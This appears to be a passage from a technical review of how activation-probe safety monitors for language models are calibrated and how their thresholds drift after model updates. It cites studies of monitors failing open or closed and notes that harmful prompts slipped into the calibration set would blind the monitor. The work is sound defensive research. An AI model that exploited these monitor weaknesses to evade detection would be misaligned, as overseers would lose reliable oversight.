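A threshold based on the minimum number of negatives is usually too strict. On average, only 1 in 300 new harmless inputs scores above the highest of 299 negatives, so a monitor certified for a 1% false-alarm rate would typically have a rate of 0.33%. For a probe with d′ = 3, this lowers detection from 75% to about 61%. With more negatives, researchers can safely set the threshold at the second- or third-highest score, and so on, which brings the actual rate closer to the limit. Gao had only 69 negatives for the high-stakes monitor, so had to use the highest score for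 the 5% limit and the third-highest for the 10% limit. This largely explains why the actual rates were so low.

The examples also have to be independent. Gao's test with web-browsing agents recorded 2,237 steps, but they came from far fewer task templates. Only 23 independent negative templates were available to set the threshold, and even a 10% limit requires 29. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Its false-positive rate of zero would look like a success if the sample size were not reported.

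Kramár and colleagues had 33,132 ordinary short requests, enough to test a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but only 812 long harmless inputs. The selected probe flagged about ten of the long inputs, a false-alarm rate of 1.2% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 2.3%. The plain attention probe flagged none of them, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. Positive examples can also be scarce. Gao's agent monitor detected 0 of 38 cases, which is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 9%.

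A company with real traffic can easily collect negatives, since nearly all of that traffic is harmless. At a threshold that flags 0.1% of requests, a reviewer would have to check about 100 alarms per 100,000 requests to count the false ones. This check matters most at very strict thresholds. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches every harmful request and has a false-positive rate of 0.01% raises about as many correct alarms as false ones. Counting every alarm as false would then double the estimated false-positive rate.

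A certified limit holds only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. In Gao's test with planted instructions, thresholds certified to flag at most 10% of safe cases flagged 14 or 15 of 75 (19% to 20%). If the distribution had stayed the same, the probability of flagging 14 or more would have been 0.2%. More calibration examples from the old tasks would not have corrected this, nor would they correct for an update to the monitored model.

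## A frozen monitor after its model is updated

A company may update a monitored model but keep the old probe and threshold. The probe then scores activations from a model it was not trained on. The update may make harmful and harmless requests harder to separate, or it may shift both sets of scores in the same direction and leave the threshold in the wrong place.

Suppose harmless requests have a mean score of 0 and harmful ones a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33:

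| Change to every score | d′ | AUROC | False positives | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Add 1 | 3 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% |
| Subtract 1 | 3 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 3 | 0.983 | 6.0% | 93% |

Even multiplying the scores leaves d-prime unchanged, because it stretches the gap and the spread by the same factor.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, compared the two failures on artificial data. A large shift of every score left the AUROC at 0.804 but cut accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% as much accuracy as retraining the probe. When Varshney weakened the signal instead, a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% as much. To tell the failures apart, Varshney recommends scoring the same inputs with both models and regressing the new scores on the old ones. A pure shift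 gives a slope of 1 and a changed intercept, while a weaker signal lowers the slope.

### Eighteen test cells

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested frozen probes on real model updates. They trained linear probes on 4,000 prompts to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, and set thresholds that flagged 1% of benign prompts on the old model. Then they applied the same probes and thresholds to the new model.

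The study covers 18 cells, each pairing one update with one dataset, in two phases of nine. Phase 1 has seven updates, two of them tested on both datasets. Six of the seven go from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to its chat version, called an instruct model. The seventh goes from the Llama 3 base model to Llama 3.1. Phase 2 has nine updates, mostly between releases of instruct models or between successive stages of their training. All the models have at most 9 billion parameters.

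In Phase 1, the threshold came from 1,000 benign prompts, so it sat near the tenth-highest score. The true false-positive rate of such a threshold can easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%, depending on which 1,000 prompts were chosen. Shire and Kim therefore pooled the benign prompts for setting and testing the threshold, randomly split them again 1,000 times, chose a new threshold on the old model each time, and averaged the results. Phase 2 used 5,000 prompts for the threshold, which narrows the range to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

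They say that a monitor "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less. Eight of the nine Phase 1 cells failed closed. In Phase 2, two failed closed, one failed open and six did neither. The table shows some of the cells:

| Update | False positives, new ÷ old | Detection, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct (Aegis data) | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
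| Mistral 7B, base to instruct (WildGuardMix data) | 9.5 | 71.3% → 89.4% | 0.970 → 0.967 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first stage of chat training | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

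The false-alarm rate rose most for Mistral on the Aegis data, from 1.01% to 15.12%, or from about 10,000 to 151,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. The ratio of 17.4 is an average over the random divisions, so it differs from the ratio of the two average rates. The AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cells.

In all ten cells that failed closed, the monitors caught more harmful prompts but also raised many more false alarms. The Mistral Instruct monitor failed in the opposite direction and missed almost two thirds of harmful prompts after the update, although its AUROC was still 0.973.

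The usual conversion from AUROC to detection rate, which assumes normal scores with equal variances, works fairly well on these data. Before the update, an AUROC of 0.917 implies 36% detection at 1% false positives, and Shire and Kim observed 39.6%. An AUROC of 0.970 implies 63%, and they observed 71.3%. For the updated Mistral model, the conversion predicts 81% detection at the actual false-positive rate of 15.12%, and the observed rate was 79.1%. The AUROC therefore still described how well the probe separated the classes, but the monitor was operating at a different point on the ROC curve.

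### What may have caused the differences

In Phase 1, Shire and Kim gave the instruct models plain prompts without the markers that normally surround a user's message, but in Phase 2 they included the markers. Some of the shift in Phase 1 may therefore come from the unusual input rather than from turning a base model into a chat model. The study can't separate these two explanations, so the contrast between the phases doesn't show that turning a base model into a chat model is especially disruptive.

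The direction of the failure can also depend on the probe. The main Phase 2 probes average activations over the user's message, and two cells failed closed with them. Neither cell failed closed with probes that read only the last token of the formatted prompt. OLMo's false-positive rate fell to 0.53 times its old value instead of rising to 5.9 times. For the update from Llama 3 Instruct to Llama 3.1 Instruct, the rate fell to 0.495 times its old value instead of rising to 2.3 times, so that cell failed open. Shire and Kim also reselected the layer and regularization for the last-token probes, so the change in tokens may not be the only cause.

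With thresholds set for 5% false positives, the Mistral Instruct cell still failed open, but only five cells failed closed. This is partly because the same shift in scores has a smaller relative effect on a 5% false positive rate than on a 1% rate. If benign scores are normally distributed and rise by 0.3 standard deviations, a 1% rate more than doubles to 2.1%, while a 5% rate rises to 8.9%, which is less than double.

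To compare kinds of training more directly, Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B themselves. After 25 steps on a safety dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. They suggest that safety training moved benign prompts toward the side the probe classifies as harmful. They correctly predicted that the safety dataset would do more damage than general instructions after 25, 100 and 400 steps. They also predicted that damage would grow with more training, but it was largest after 25 steps.

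### Judging staleness by AUROC

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, proposed AUROC criteria for deciding when an update has made a probe stale. The criteria apply only to probes with an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update. Such a probe is stale if its AUROC falls by 0.05 or more, or ends below 0.70. None of Shire and Kim's 18 cells is stale by these criteria.

Duan tested 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the monitor's AUROC by at least 0.05 in only about 2% of cases and never left it below 0.70. Fine-tuning lowered it by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left it below 0.70 in about 14%. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes for prompts that a model should refuse were the most stable.

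These are losses of sensitivity, which moving the threshold can't restore but retraining the probe usually can. In a smaller test, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the updated models still represented the information, but the old probe direction no longer detected it well. Duan did not measure the false-positive rate at the old threshold, so the two studies don't contradict each other. A monitor can have reduced sensitivity, a misplaced threshold, or both.

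The AUROC fell often in Duan's study but barely changed in Shire and Kim's, and Shire and Kim do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that Duan's probes read only the last token, while Shire and Kim's main probes average over many. When Shire and Kim used the last token in Phase 2, the largest AUROC change was 0.048, compared with 0.004 when averaging. This explanation would also fit the results on typing errors, where last-token probes were the most fragile.

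A fall of 0.05 in AUROC is a lenient limit for a good probe. A drop from 0.98 to 0.93 cuts detection at 1% false positives from 72% to 41%. For Duan's probes for high-stakes situations, the median change was only −0.014 in AUROC but −11.7 percentage points in detection at 1% false positives. The individual figures are rough because each test set had only about 150 negatives, but the normal conversion predicts a similar loss of about 13 points.

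Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, also used the AUROC to decide whether probes for harmful requests could be reused. Tsatsos took probes from four base models and applied them to the chat and reasoning models that developers had built from those bases. On the main test set, the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and Tsatsos concluded that the probes were reusable. However, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of a separate set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. These false alarms aren't evidence of drift, because Tsatsos used the classifier's default threshold, not one chosen for a target rate. But someone who reused these probes because of their AUROC could get many false alarms.

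The same problem occurs without probes. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that decides whether to approve commands. After quantization, its AUROC for recognizing dangerous commands fell from 0.895 to 0.830, while the share of dangerous commands it approved rose from about 41% to 89%. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variances and only their separation had changed, the share would have risen to about 58%, so most of the rise seems to come from a shift in the scores relative to the model's approval threshold.

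### The mean and spread of benign scores

Shire and Kim explain most of the drift with just two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. Let these be μ₀ and σ₀ on the old model and μ₁ and σ₁ on the new one. Their two-moment model converts each old score x into

x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the converted scores reach the threshold. This shifts and stretches the old distribution but keeps its shape, so it doesn't assume that the scores are normal.

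Phase 2 tested the two-moment model on 63 cells, covering nine updates at seven layers each. The predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57 cells (90.5%). But the actual rate changed by less than that factor in 41 cells, so always predicting no change would have been right 65% of the time. On the other 22 cells, the two-moment model was right in 17, and a model that only shifted the scores was right in nine.

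The change in spread mattered more in Phase 1. The false-positive rate moved by more than a factor of 1.5 in 120 cells. The two-moment model was right in 103 of them, and the shift alone was right in 32. However, the two-moment model can explain a change only after the fact, because it uses the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it estimates.

Shire and Kim registered their predictions for the 63 cells before they had any Phase 2 evaluation scores. They predicted that at least 80% would be within a factor of 1.5 and that the two-moment model would beat the shift alone, and both predictions held. They picked out the 22 cells afterwards. They did not register a prediction for the main result, how many monitors failed open or closed, and they chose the cutoff of a factor of two after seeing the first Phase 1 scores. They registered predictions as dated entries in their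 own repository, not in a public registry. Across the whole study, 69 of their 107 registered predictions held.

### Checking for drift without new labels

The same two numbers give a check that a company can run after an update. It needs the benign prompts that originally set the threshold T, but no harmful prompts or new labels. The company runs these prompts through the new model, computes the new mean and standard deviation of their scores, and compares the normal tails above the threshold:

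G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

If the old scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the 1% threshold is 2.33. If the new scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, that threshold is only 1.52 standard deviations above the new mean, so the false-positive rate is about 6.4% and G is 6.4. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Shire and Kim tested this on 156 combinations of Phase 1 cell and layer. They counted a combination as damaged if its false-positive rate on other benign prompts had at least doubled or at least halved. The AUROC rule in the table uses Duan's two limits, a fall of 0.05 or a final value below 0.70.

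| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate, G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the distribution of benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |

The AUROC rule flagged only two of the 156 combinations. The general test for a changed distribution found the most damage but also flagged almost half of the harmless updates, because many changes in the scores don't affect the share of scores above the threshold.

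Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the formula. The formula could be more useful with few prompts, because it uses the mean and standard deviation of all 200 scores, while a count at a 1% rate depends on the two highest. Shire and Kim correctly predicted that the formula would rank cells better than the count with 200 prompts. They did not register predictions for the detection rates in the table.

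### Re-setting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has drifted, the simplest repair is to keep the probe, score the stored benign prompts on the new model, and choose a new threshold that 1% of them reach. In the nine Phase 1 cells, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

Those averages are over 1,000 random divisions of the prompts, but a company sets its threshold from only one. A threshold based on 1,000 prompts still has the chance error described earlier, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Only more benign prompts can reduce that error.

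A new threshold does not restore lost sensitivity. On the Aegis data, the Mistral probe detected 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after it with a new threshold. With the old threshold, it detected 79.1% after the update because that threshold was too low for the new scores. For the Mistral Instruct monitor that failed open, the AUROC of 0.973 implies that a new threshold would raise detection from 36.5% to about 66%, still below the original 73.8%.

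The benign prompts have to be labeled correctly, because very few of them determine the threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target for the false-positive rate, ten harmful prompts that score above all the benign ones would push the threshold above every benign prompt. The monitor would then miss most harmful requests, whether the ten were mislabeled by accident or added deliberately. The prompts also have to resemble the harmless requests the monitor receives, or the new threshold will give the wrong false-positive rate in use.

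Instead of stored prompts, a company could use live traffic, which is plentiful and current, to set the new threshold. It would record what share of requests scored above the old threshold before the update, then choose a new threshold that flags the same share afterwards. This works as long as harmful requests stay equally common. In Shire and Kim's test, raising the share of harmful requests from 1% to 5% cut the false-positive rate to between 12% and 31% of its target, because harmful requests made up more of the fixed share being flagged. On the Aegis data, the detection rate fell to between 20% and 23%.

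Many monitors have several thresholds, such as one for blocking a request and a lower one for logging it. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, therefore converts the whole range of scores after each update. A converted score of 0.5 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and a score of 0.3 to a rate of 1%. On held-out card payments, for target rates from 10% down to 0.1%, the actual rates were within 2.3% of their targets. Berlin evaluates detection separately by comparing the old and new classifiers at the same false-positive rate, which requires labeled positives.

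Another repair keeps the threshold and maps the new model's activations back onto the old model's, using unlabeled prompts run through both models. Duan found that this repaired all 111 cases that needed it, as measured by AUROC. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach, describing each input by its similarity to a set of reference inputs, and reports that probes built this way keep more of their performance after updates than standard probes do. But Shire and Kim found that mapping the activations back often left the threshold in the wrong place. With one type of map, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine Phase 1 cells, and with another it was off by that much in six. A company that repairs a probe by mapping activations still has to measure its false-positive rate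 on benign prompts.
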